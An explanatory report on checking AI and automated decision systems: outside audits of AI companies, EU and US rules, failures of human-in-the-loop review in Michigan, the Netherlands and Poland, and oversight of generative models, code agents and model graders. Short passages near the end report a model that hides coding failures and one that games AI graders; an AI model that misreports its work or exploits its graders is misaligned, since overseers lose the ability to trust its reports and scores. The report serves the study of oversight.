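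*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it.

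The concern about METR's power is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors place examiners inside large banks. But those examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its conduct, and a bank can't end the examinations because it dislikes a report. METR has only its agreement with Anthropic and its ability to publish. Publishing can still have an effect because customers, investors and legislators read the reviews, but usually after the company has made its decision. METR's record counts in its favour on the question of its ties to Anthropic. It published criticism of a company that could have vetoed the review, although two reviews can't show how it would behave in a serious dispute.

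### What the rules require before deployment

As of December 2026, few rules require an outsider to approve an AI system before use. Medical devices are a partial exception, but the FDA usually clears them based on their similarity to an earlier product.

| Rule | Who carries out the check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | The provider | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
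| EU AI Act, biometric systems on the list | The provider if it fully follows recognised standards, otherwise an outside body | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires, often an outside body | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| US federal agencies' high-impact AI | The agency, including staff from outside the project | In force, with waivers |
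| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | The bank's own or hired validators | Not enforceable, and excludes generative AI |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors whom the companies hire | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| NIST's drafts on TEVV | Anyone who chooses to use them | Voluntary |

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed duties, which apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and many public benefits, and safety components of products such as lifts. Providers must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. They must look for biases that could harm people and test the system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. They must also design it so that people can oversee it in use.

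These duties address several of the faults described earlier. A developer required to check whether its data represented the intended patients could well notice a missing group. But requiring error-free data does less to prevent problems with a proxy label, because the cost records in the health software were accurate records of cost.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the list, the provider does this itself by examining its own quality procedures and technical documents. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. A CE mark on hiring software will therefore usually mean that its maker believes the software complies. Authorities can demand the documents, order corrections or take the system off the market, but they will normally do so after people have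 begun to rely on it.

These requirements were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The EU postponed them in 2026, largely because the technical standards that providers need to show compliance weren't ready. Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt from most of them unless the provider significantly changes the design, though those that public authorities use have a separate deadline. Other duties, for general-purpose models, have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful of these models must evaluate them and test how they respond to deliberate attempts to cause failures.

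US federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects how it will work in practice. The agency must also write an impact assessment that includes a review by someone in the agency who wasn't involved in developing the system. If a vendor won't share its code or data, the agency must test the system another way, such as by sending it queries and studying the answers, as the Houston district could have done.

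Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example when it would create an unacceptable obstacle to important work. The agency must track waivers and report them to the budget office. These rules give the memorandum more force than the bank guidance, but the agency that wants to use the system still decides whether the test was good enough and whether to grant a waiver.

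Neither of NIST's two drafts on testing and evaluation (a 2025 outline for a standard and the August 2026 TEVV-Athlon framework) requires anyone to test anything. Their main use is to give buyers and reviewers common terms. A contract that requires "validation" is easier to enforce if both sides have agreed on a document that defines the term.

The newest commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month later, so the companies will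 probably hire auditors before those standards are settled. The commitments are voluntary, and hiring an auditor doesn't by itself give the auditor the power to stop a model's release.

### The case against mandatory outside review

Governments could go further and require an independent body to approve every high-risk system. The cost would fall most heavily on small developers. A $300,000 review would take 30% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $1 million, but 0.003% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. Large companies might welcome the rule because it would keep competitors out. Governments could reduce the problem by subsidising reviews for small firms, or by requiring reviews only where a failure could seriously harm people. But an exemption based on revenue alone would be a mistake, because a small company's model that decides who gets medical care can harm patients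 as badly as a large company's.

Waiting for approval can harm patients, as a long silent trial can. Europe tightened its medical device rules in 2017, then had to extend the transition period in 2023, partly because the outside bodies that certify devices could not handle the work in time. Hospitals risked losing products they had used safely for years.

Software also changes faster than most devices. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every two and a half months. If an outside review took three months, each approval would arrive after the next version was ready. Reviewers could examine the company's process once and then repeat only the most important tests on each update. That would be quicker, but the April 2025 update would probably have qualified for this shorter check, because OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle.

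Expertise is a harder limit because money can't quickly supply it. A team of six that spends three months on each assessment can complete four a year. Reviewing 1,000 systems annually would take 250 such teams, or 1,500 people who understand the technology and have no stake in the companies that employ most of the experts. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, responded to METR's new access by saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. An unqualified reviewer who could see every document and legally block a release could do more harm than good.

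The bank model is a partial solution to the shortage. A company can use its own staff as reviewers if they report to someone other than the head of development, and an outside body can inspect a sample of their work. This takes fewer outsiders than repeating every test, but the sample has to include releases the internal reviewers approved as well as those they questioned.

Critics also worry that mandatory review would turn into box-ticking, in which companies produce the documents reviewers expect and reviewers confirm only that the documents exist. The Society of Actuaries' comparison of health software is good evidence for this. The Society was independent of the vendors, but it judged their products by how well they predicted cost, so it did not expose the racial bias. A law requiring every vendor to pass that test would have given official approval to software that predicted the wrong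 outcome.

Reviewers paid by the company whose work they check have a further reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

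The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring chimney smoke is also simpler than judging an AI model, since a second inspector can repeat the reading with the same instrument. But the experiment is strong evidence that outside review can be worthless under one set of incentives and useful under another. Under the White House Accord, the companies choose and pay their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

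Regulators could copy the Gujarat design for the riskiest systems. A public body would choose the reviewer, a levy on developers would pay the fee, and a second team would recheck a few reviews each year. The reviewers would need to question the specification as well as test the system against it, or they would repeat the actuaries' mistake. For lower-risk systems, it would be more practical to let companies review themselves but make them publish who did the review, what the reviewers could examine, and which releases they delayed or changed.

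## Whether checking decisions in use can replace review beforehand

Outside reviews and silent trials cost money and delay releases. An organisation could try to skip them by releasing a system early and having a person check each decision. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this kind of human checking as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

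The argument that checking in use makes pre-release review unnecessary has four premises:

1. A person sees every output that could seriously affect someone.
2. That person has the time and information to judge it.
3. The error is visible in a single case.
4. The person will overrule the system when it is wrong.

If all four were true, a faulty model would do little harm beyond wasting staff time, but errors get through if any one is false.

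### MiDAS and the decisions nobody saw

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to find and punish benefit fraud. MiDAS was rule-based and had not learnt from data. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS is still a good test of the first premise, which is about whether anyone saw the decisions, regardless of how the software made them.

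MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had told the agency, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two differed. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, MiDAS automatically found them guilty of deliberate fraud. It did the same if they ticked certain boxes, even if they also said the mistake was unintentional. The software then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the software could seize their tax refunds, and the agency could take part of their wages. A consulting firm had advised the state to have MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency let the software make many of them alone.

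The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). A widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).

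The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, but they may have received clearer cases. Their findings were still wrong almost half the time. One likely reason is that staff who decided fraud cases used the same rules as the software, such as treating silence as proof of fraud, and so made the same mistakes.

In 2017 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal lawsuit, confirming that trained staff would review all potential fraud cases (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). It also refunded $20.8 million that year. In January 2024 a state court approved a further $20 million settlement (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The money went to about 3,000 people, some of whom had lost their homes or gone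 bankrupt (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). In a separate case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the agency's supervisors were not liable because the plaintiffs hadn't shown a breach of clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identifies, so a legislature can address the first premise. But a small review before release would have been much cheaper. If 85% of findings were wrong and reviewers could recognise only half of the errors, the earlier sampling formula gives a 94% chance that they would have found at least one error in five cases. They would have needed evidence from outside MiDAS, such as phone calls to the claimants. Records described by Government Technology also suggest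 that a major fault in importing data often led the software to issue fraud findings based on incomplete information.

### What Dutch officials could not see

A person can look at every case and still not know enough to judge it. From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities used a "risk classification model" to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model learnt from experience and could change how it worked without a programmer's help. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that civil servants could not see what information had produced an applicant's score.

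The model considered whether applicants had Dutch citizenship and gave higher scores to those who didn't. An official who knew this could have objected, but one who saw only a high score had a reason to suspect the family and no way to question that reason. When parents asked what was wrong with their applications, the authorities often didn't answer.

The check also came too late to prevent some of the harm, because when the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits before investigating. The authorities were under pressure to recover enough money to cover the cost of fraud detection, which gave them a reason to find fraud.

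Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. The model was only part of the cause, and Amnesty International doesn't attribute all the harm to it. Harsh rules also let officials treat a missing signature as fraud. Nobody can say how many families would have been spared if staff had seen the reasons for each score. But the authorities had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model, and a reviewer who read its list of inputs would have found citizenship on it.

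Lack of time can have the same effect as lack of information. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a Polish system that sorted jobseekers into three categories to decide how much help each would get. Employment advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or banned overrides.

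Giving staff more time to check each case reduces the savings that led the organisation to automate. Suppose an official has 60 cases to check in a 7.5-hour day, which allows 7.5 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, the office needs four times as many officials. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that one aim of MiDAS was to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. An agency that plans to save money by cutting staff is unlikely to pay for careful checks on every case.

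### Errors that appear only in totals

The strongest objection to the argument is that some errors are not visible in any single case. More time, better training and greater authority don't help an official catch these errors, because nothing in the case being checked looks wrong.

Suppose a benefits office has applicants from two groups. In each group, one application in five has a minor discrepancy, such as a late payment. A model chooses which of these to investigate.

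| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with a minor discrepancy | 200 | 200 |
| Sent for investigation | 40 | 120 |
| Share of discrepancies investigated | 20% | 60% |

An official opens each of the 160 selected files, finds a real discrepancy and approves the investigation. Every decision is reasonable, but people in group B are three times as likely to face an investigation for the same minor fault. The evidence is in the 240 files the model didn't select, which nobody opens. Showing the official the reasons for each score might not help. If the model relies on postcodes that differ between the groups, the explanation for each file will mention a postcode, and the official may see no harm in that.

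Risk scores have a similar problem. Suppose a model gives some people in group B a 30% risk of default when their true risk is 20%. Whether any one of them defaults doesn't show that 30% was wrong. Staff would need to follow about 150 such people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This also helps explain why doctors who saw one patient's score at a time corrected so little of the bias in the health-cost software.

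In Rotterdam, journalists exposed bias in a welfare-fraud model by testing the model itself. Lighthouse Reports describes how they interviewed people who had been investigated for fraud and built typical profiles, such as a mother struggling financially and a migrant man in an ethnically mixed neighbourhood. Both profiles scored higher as the journalists added these traits, and higher still when they made the person young with poor Dutch. A caseworker can't make this comparison because they see each applicant with only one set of traits. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) reports that, in a later Dutch case, a system for detecting abuse of student grants was more likely to flag students from racialised groups and those in vocational education, a difference in rates that no single student's file could have shown.

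An organisation can also count decisions by group after release. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests auditing a fixed share of logged decisions, for example 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. This could reveal the pattern in the table, but it is a review of the whole system, which the argument was meant to make unnecessary. By the time there are enough decisions to count, people in group B have already been investigated. The office could have done the same count before release by running the model on last year's applications.

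### Automation bias and needless overrides

The person checking may not correct an error even when it is visible. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Researchers can measure the effect of wrong advice by counting how often people who first answer correctly switch to the system's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, explains that this separates automation bias from other errors in thinking.

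Automation bias varies greatly in size. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer, saw advice and could then change their answer. The researchers classed 9.0% of responses in one sample and 3.9% in the other as automation bias. They measured only how often people followed wrong advice, so the results don't show how often people would miss a problem that the system also missed.

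Radiologists did much worse in a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, in which 27 of them read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. The effect may have been larger partly because the radiologists saw the suggestion before committing to an answer, but reading a mammogram is also a very different task.

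*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. Many workplaces make it harder to disagree with a machine than to agree with it. Under the consultants' proposal for MiDAS, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have had to get a manager's approval.

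Other people may notice a problem and decide it isn't theirs to fix. EDPS describes a 2025 study by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

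Telling staff to be more sceptical can lead them to reject correct advice, a mistake people also made in the apartment-price experiments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of how well people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone.

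Suppose staff check 1,000 yes/no decisions. They overrule 60% of the wrong ones, but also 5% of the right ones.

| Model's error rate | Wrong before checking | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 300 | 25 | 225 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |

If *e* is the model's error rate, *r* the share of wrong decisions that staff overrule and *f* the share of right ones, checking reduces the number of errors only when *re* > *f*(1 − *e*). The staff in the table greatly improve the worst model, but still leave 225 errors, while the best model makes only 20 with no checking at all. They make the best model worse. (This counts every error equally. If wrongly accusing someone of fraud is much worse than missing a fraud, checking can be worthwhile even when it adds errors of the milder kind.)

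A low override rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is right. Charette cites an automated system for rating US veterans' disabilities, in which staff overrode only 2% of 1.4 million ratings. The system awarded significantly more than human raters would have approved, so staff were probably accepting many ratings they would not have given themselves. The same override rate could be ideal if the system were accurate.

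### When oversight becomes an excuse

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect, since they follow wrong advice and reject right advice. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they let governments adopt flawed or controversial algorithms without fixing the underlying problems. An agency can answer its critics by saying that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

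Green proposes that agencies be required, before deploying an algorithm, to justify using it and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. This would extend pre-release review to the people who check the algorithm's outputs. An agency would have to test its caseworkers working with the model, just as it tests the model itself, and include cases where the model is wrong.

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS similarly warns that an organisation may put off thorough testing because it believes staff will catch any errors. One of its examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. The providers assumed that oncologists would catch bad recommendations, but many lacked the time or understanding to challenge them. Cases like this make the risk plausible, but they don't show how often organisations with human checkers test less than others.

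According to the EDPS's 2026 checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should not go into production until the organisation has dealt with the risks. An organisation can apply this rule only if it finds out before release how often people will have to intervene.

### What people in use can do better

Checking decisions in use still has value. EDPS thinks oversight may matter most while a system is running, because a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. Reviewers working before release can't stop an output about a claimant who hasn't applied yet.

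People who use a model's outputs often have information that the model lacks. Green describes call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score, and the screeners were less likely to follow the score in those cases. They had other information about the families, including what the caller had told them. This outside information made the errors detectable, as it does in pre-release review.

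A person could also have helped some of the people MiDAS accused. One plaintiff said she never got the questionnaires because the agency had sent them to an old address. The post office later returned several of the agency's letters as undeliverable. The rule treated her failure to reply as fraud, but a clerk who saw the returned mail could have looked for a new address.

Appeals need people too, because someone has to listen to an explanation that doesn't fit the form. They can also reveal a fault in the whole system. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state's Auditor General found only 8% of appealed fraud findings had been upheld. Lawyers had already noticed a sharp rise in appeals. But appeals can't be the main safeguard, since many claimants didn't learn of the accusation in time to appeal. None of the 62,784 findings in the agency's later review had been appealed, and 70% of them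 were wrong.

The best argument for checking decisions in use is that conditions change after a system is released. A legislature may change who qualifies for a benefit, or a hospital may start recording blood tests differently. Tests done before release can't include cases that don't exist yet. A caseworker who sees several strange results in one morning may be the first to notice the problem, but this only helps if they can act on it. The EDPS checklist recommends giving operators authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It also recommends limiting their workload, having them regularly practice deciding without the system, and planting errors to measure how accurately and quickly they respond.

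### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that will use it.

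As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Under a separate article, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

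These requirements address some of the failures described above. The Dutch officials could not have interpreted a score whose basis they couldn't see, and the Polish advisers whose managers banned overrides could not have reversed an output. The requirement on automation bias is weaker, because a provider's warning about the bias doesn't give people the time or evidence to resist it.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exemptions for some police, border and asylum work. For other high-risk systems, one person watching a dashboard could be enough if that suits the risk.

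Two people who check a match can catch a mistaken identity, but they can't tell from one match whether the system makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces. The Act addresses that problem through separate duties to examine data for bias and test the system before sale, which a provider can't avoid by adding a human overseer.

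## Generative models and agents: when there is more output than people can read

Human overseers can't stop a bad output they haven't seen, and generative models produce far more than anyone can look at. A generative model creates new content, such as text, images or code, whereas a predictive model gives a score or picks a category. An agent is a generative model with access to tools, so its output can be a command that another program carries out immediately.

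### What changes when the output is text, code or actions

Developers usually finish a generative model before they know most of its uses. In pre-training, as Maghool and Ceravolo describe it, the model learns from huge collections of mostly unlabelled material, much of it from the internet. Developers then adapt the model with smaller datasets, human ratings or written instructions. Predictive models often skip pre-training because developers train them directly for one task. With a generative model, the specification for a particular job may be two sentences that a user wrote the same day. Using a model for a new task without checking it counts as level 0 on Biecek and Samek's scale of model evaluation, which runs from 0 to 5.

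Reviewers of generative models also have no single right answer to check against. They can score a credit model by counting how often it correctly predicted whether a borrower would repay. But a summary of a long report can be good in many ways, and a bad one may contain no false sentence but leave out the finding that mattered. Reviewers can test a credit model on a sample of last year's loan applications, but no sample covers everything people will ask a chatbot.

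*Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (Fekete, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of generative models into three groups. Reviewers can find unsupported outputs, such as invented facts, by comparing the text with its sources. Unstable outputs change when a user repeats or slightly rewords a request, so a reviewer has to run the request several times. Systematic distortions, such as worse answers about some groups of people, appear only across many outputs.

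Reading a model's output alone may not be enough to catch its errors. Biecek and Samek cite a 2024 study of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, in which about 1% of transcripts contained sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these invented sentences, 38% included harmful or violent language. Because the sentences are fluent, a reader may not notice them without checking the recording.

Fekete and colleagues call the time and effort needed to assess an output its verification cost. For generated text, this can be hundreds of times what it takes to produce the text. A model can write a report with 100 references in a few minutes. If looking up each reference takes five minutes, checking them all takes more than eight hours, not counting the time needed to judge the argument.

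An agent can also make an upstream error within a single piece of work, and that early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In a physics test described below, an agent built on the model GLM 5.3 made a sign error near the start of a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. A reviewer who reads only the last step may find nothing wrong.

### Deloitte's invented references

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had bought from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed the software and rules behind the automated system that the department used to penalise jobseekers who missed their obligations.

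Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the report and found up to 20 errors. According to the Associated Press (2025), the first one he noticed was a nonexistent book attributed to a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

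Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong. In October 2025 the department published a corrected version of the review, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

That defence may be true, but Rudge told the Guardian that the new version often replaced one invented source with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular evidence. False references are easy to correct, but it takes a reader who knows the subject to assess a recommendation that somebody wrote first and found support for afterwards.

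A small check would probably have turned up an invented reference. Ars Technica counted 141 sources in the original list and 127 in the corrected one. If the 14 missing sources were the invented ones, a reviewer who looked up 20 references at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes per reference, the check would have taken less than two hours.

### Code that nobody has read

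Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its Claude models wrote over 90% of the code contributed at the company in September. According to Infobae's report on the filing, daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

An increase of that size makes full human review impractical. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. Reviewing that code would have taken 15 minutes a day. At 45 times the volume, it would take more than 11 hours.

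Surveys suggest that many developers already skip some of this reading. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for a report published in January 2026. Of these, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

Automated tests catch many faults that readers miss, but they miss others. In 2026 METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests in a standard coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half, for reasons including poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program. The changes came from models released in 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better.

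Security faults are especially likely to pass ordinary tests, because a program can do everything its users ask and still let an attacker in. The security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks in 2025 and found a known type of security weakness in 45% of the results. Models did worst at preventing attacks that insert malicious scripts into web pages or false entries into logs. An earlier study cited by Biecek and Samek found weaknesses in over 35% of code suggestions from GitHub Copilot. Neither figure measures how many faults reached users, since some teams will have caught them later.

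An agent that writes both the code and its tests can also put the same misunderstanding into both. A sales team may use "active customers" to mean people who bought something this year. If a user asks for a list of them and the agent includes anyone with an account, it may write a test that expects all of those people, and the program will pass. An independent test has to come from somebody who knows what the sales team meant.

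Reviewers also can't rely on an agent's own account of its work. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report in The New Stack that OpenAI's tests found this model twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen notes that the headline doesn't state what OpenAI compared it with, so the figure gives little idea of how often the model does this. The practical advice to run the tests yourself and read the changes before accepting them is still sound.

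More output also doesn't mean more useful output. The software developer Armin Ronacher let GPT-6 Astra work almost entirely by itself for a weekend on a new version of the Python language. Ronacher (2026) reports in *Astra for Coding* that after 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process), the model had produced a lot of code and "absolutely nothing of value". A manager who counted lines of code would have thought the project was very productive. This was one informal experiment by one developer.

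### One model grading another

Many developers handle the volume by having one model grade another's output. They give the grader the output and written criteria, sometimes with a correct answer for comparison, and it returns a score, a label or a choice between two candidates. It can grade thousands of outputs in the time a person takes to read a few.

To find out whether a grader can stand in for people, researchers compare its verdicts with human ones. The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the others, so they often use Cohen's kappa:

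kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

On some tasks, models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between the experts. The exception was soundness, which the experts also agreed on least. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) compared two graders with 320 human labels of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. Each grader matched about 82% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.67, and both did worst on the question where the two human annotators agreed least.

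A grader can also match most human labels but none of those that flag a risk. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small pilot in which a model labelled the safety risk in other models' responses. It matched 72.2% of the human labels, but giving the most common label every time would have matched 79.6%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.14. The grader matched none of the human labels on the 11 responses labelled as risky, even though its instructions included the expected behaviour for each item. The human labels may contain mistakes, since they all came from one person, who had also written the test.

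Graders can give different verdicts on the same responses. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested a way to make models refuse more harmful requests and used three graders on 275,966 results. All three gave the same verdict on only 22.4% of them. For some of the tested models, switching from the majority verdict to a single grader could reverse the conclusion about whether the method had improved safety. A company that chooses its grader after seeing the results could therefore choose one that supports the conclusion it wants.

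AI graders can be biased towards whichever answer comes first, longer answers, or text from their own model. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models could often recognise their own text and tended to score it higher. Evaluation teams can reduce the effect of order by repeating each comparison with the answers swapped, and can use a grader from a different company so that no model grades its own text.

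If developers train and test a model with similar graders, the model can learn to exploit the graders' weaknesses, which will also raise its test scores. This mechanism is familiar from the GPT-4o release, where user ratings served as both a reward and a test. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted, though this is a commentator's impression.

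### When graders make the same mistakes

Two graders are a better check than one only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

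Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that graders also gave higher scores to models whose pattern of right and wrong answers was similar to their own. As with the copied label errors described earlier, the model under test gains credit for mistakes it shares with its grader.

People often save time by reading only the outputs on which two graders disagree. Suppose two graders each give the wrong yes/no verdict on 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and people settle every disagreement correctly.

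| | Errors are independent | Half of each grader's errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the graders | 82% | 90% |
| Outputs that people have to read | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Wrong verdicts that remain | 100 | 500 |

The second pair of graders lets through five times as many errors as the first, but the team can't see that. The second pair looks better to the team because its graders agree more often and leave less for people to read.

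*Whose Safety?* (2026) used this kind of review to check how a model had sorted research papers on AI ethics and safety. When the main model and a second model disagreed about whether to keep a paper, human reviewers sided with the main one in 29 of 34 cases. This is good evidence that the main model was the better of the two, but reviewing disagreements can't reveal papers that both models sorted wrongly. The researchers also compared their results with another team's classification, which could reveal such errors.

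The easiest remedy is for people to read some of the outputs on which the graders agree. In the second column of the table, 500 of the 9,000 agreed verdicts are wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain five or six errors on average. *Before You Continue* (2026), which tested whether chatbots noticed urgent dangers in a conversation, shows why this check is worthwhile. Two model graders agreed on 96.6% of the responses they both labelled, a kappa of 0.93. When a person audited a different set of labels from the same project, the kappa was only 0.53. The sets differed, and one person can be wrong, but anyone who saw only the first figure would have expected much closer agreement.

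### Judging which research is worth doing

AI companies hope to have models do safety research, and people or models will have to decide which research proposals are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge this. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

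Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Among researchers who felt strongly confident after discussion, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs for which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal as that researcher 77% of the time.

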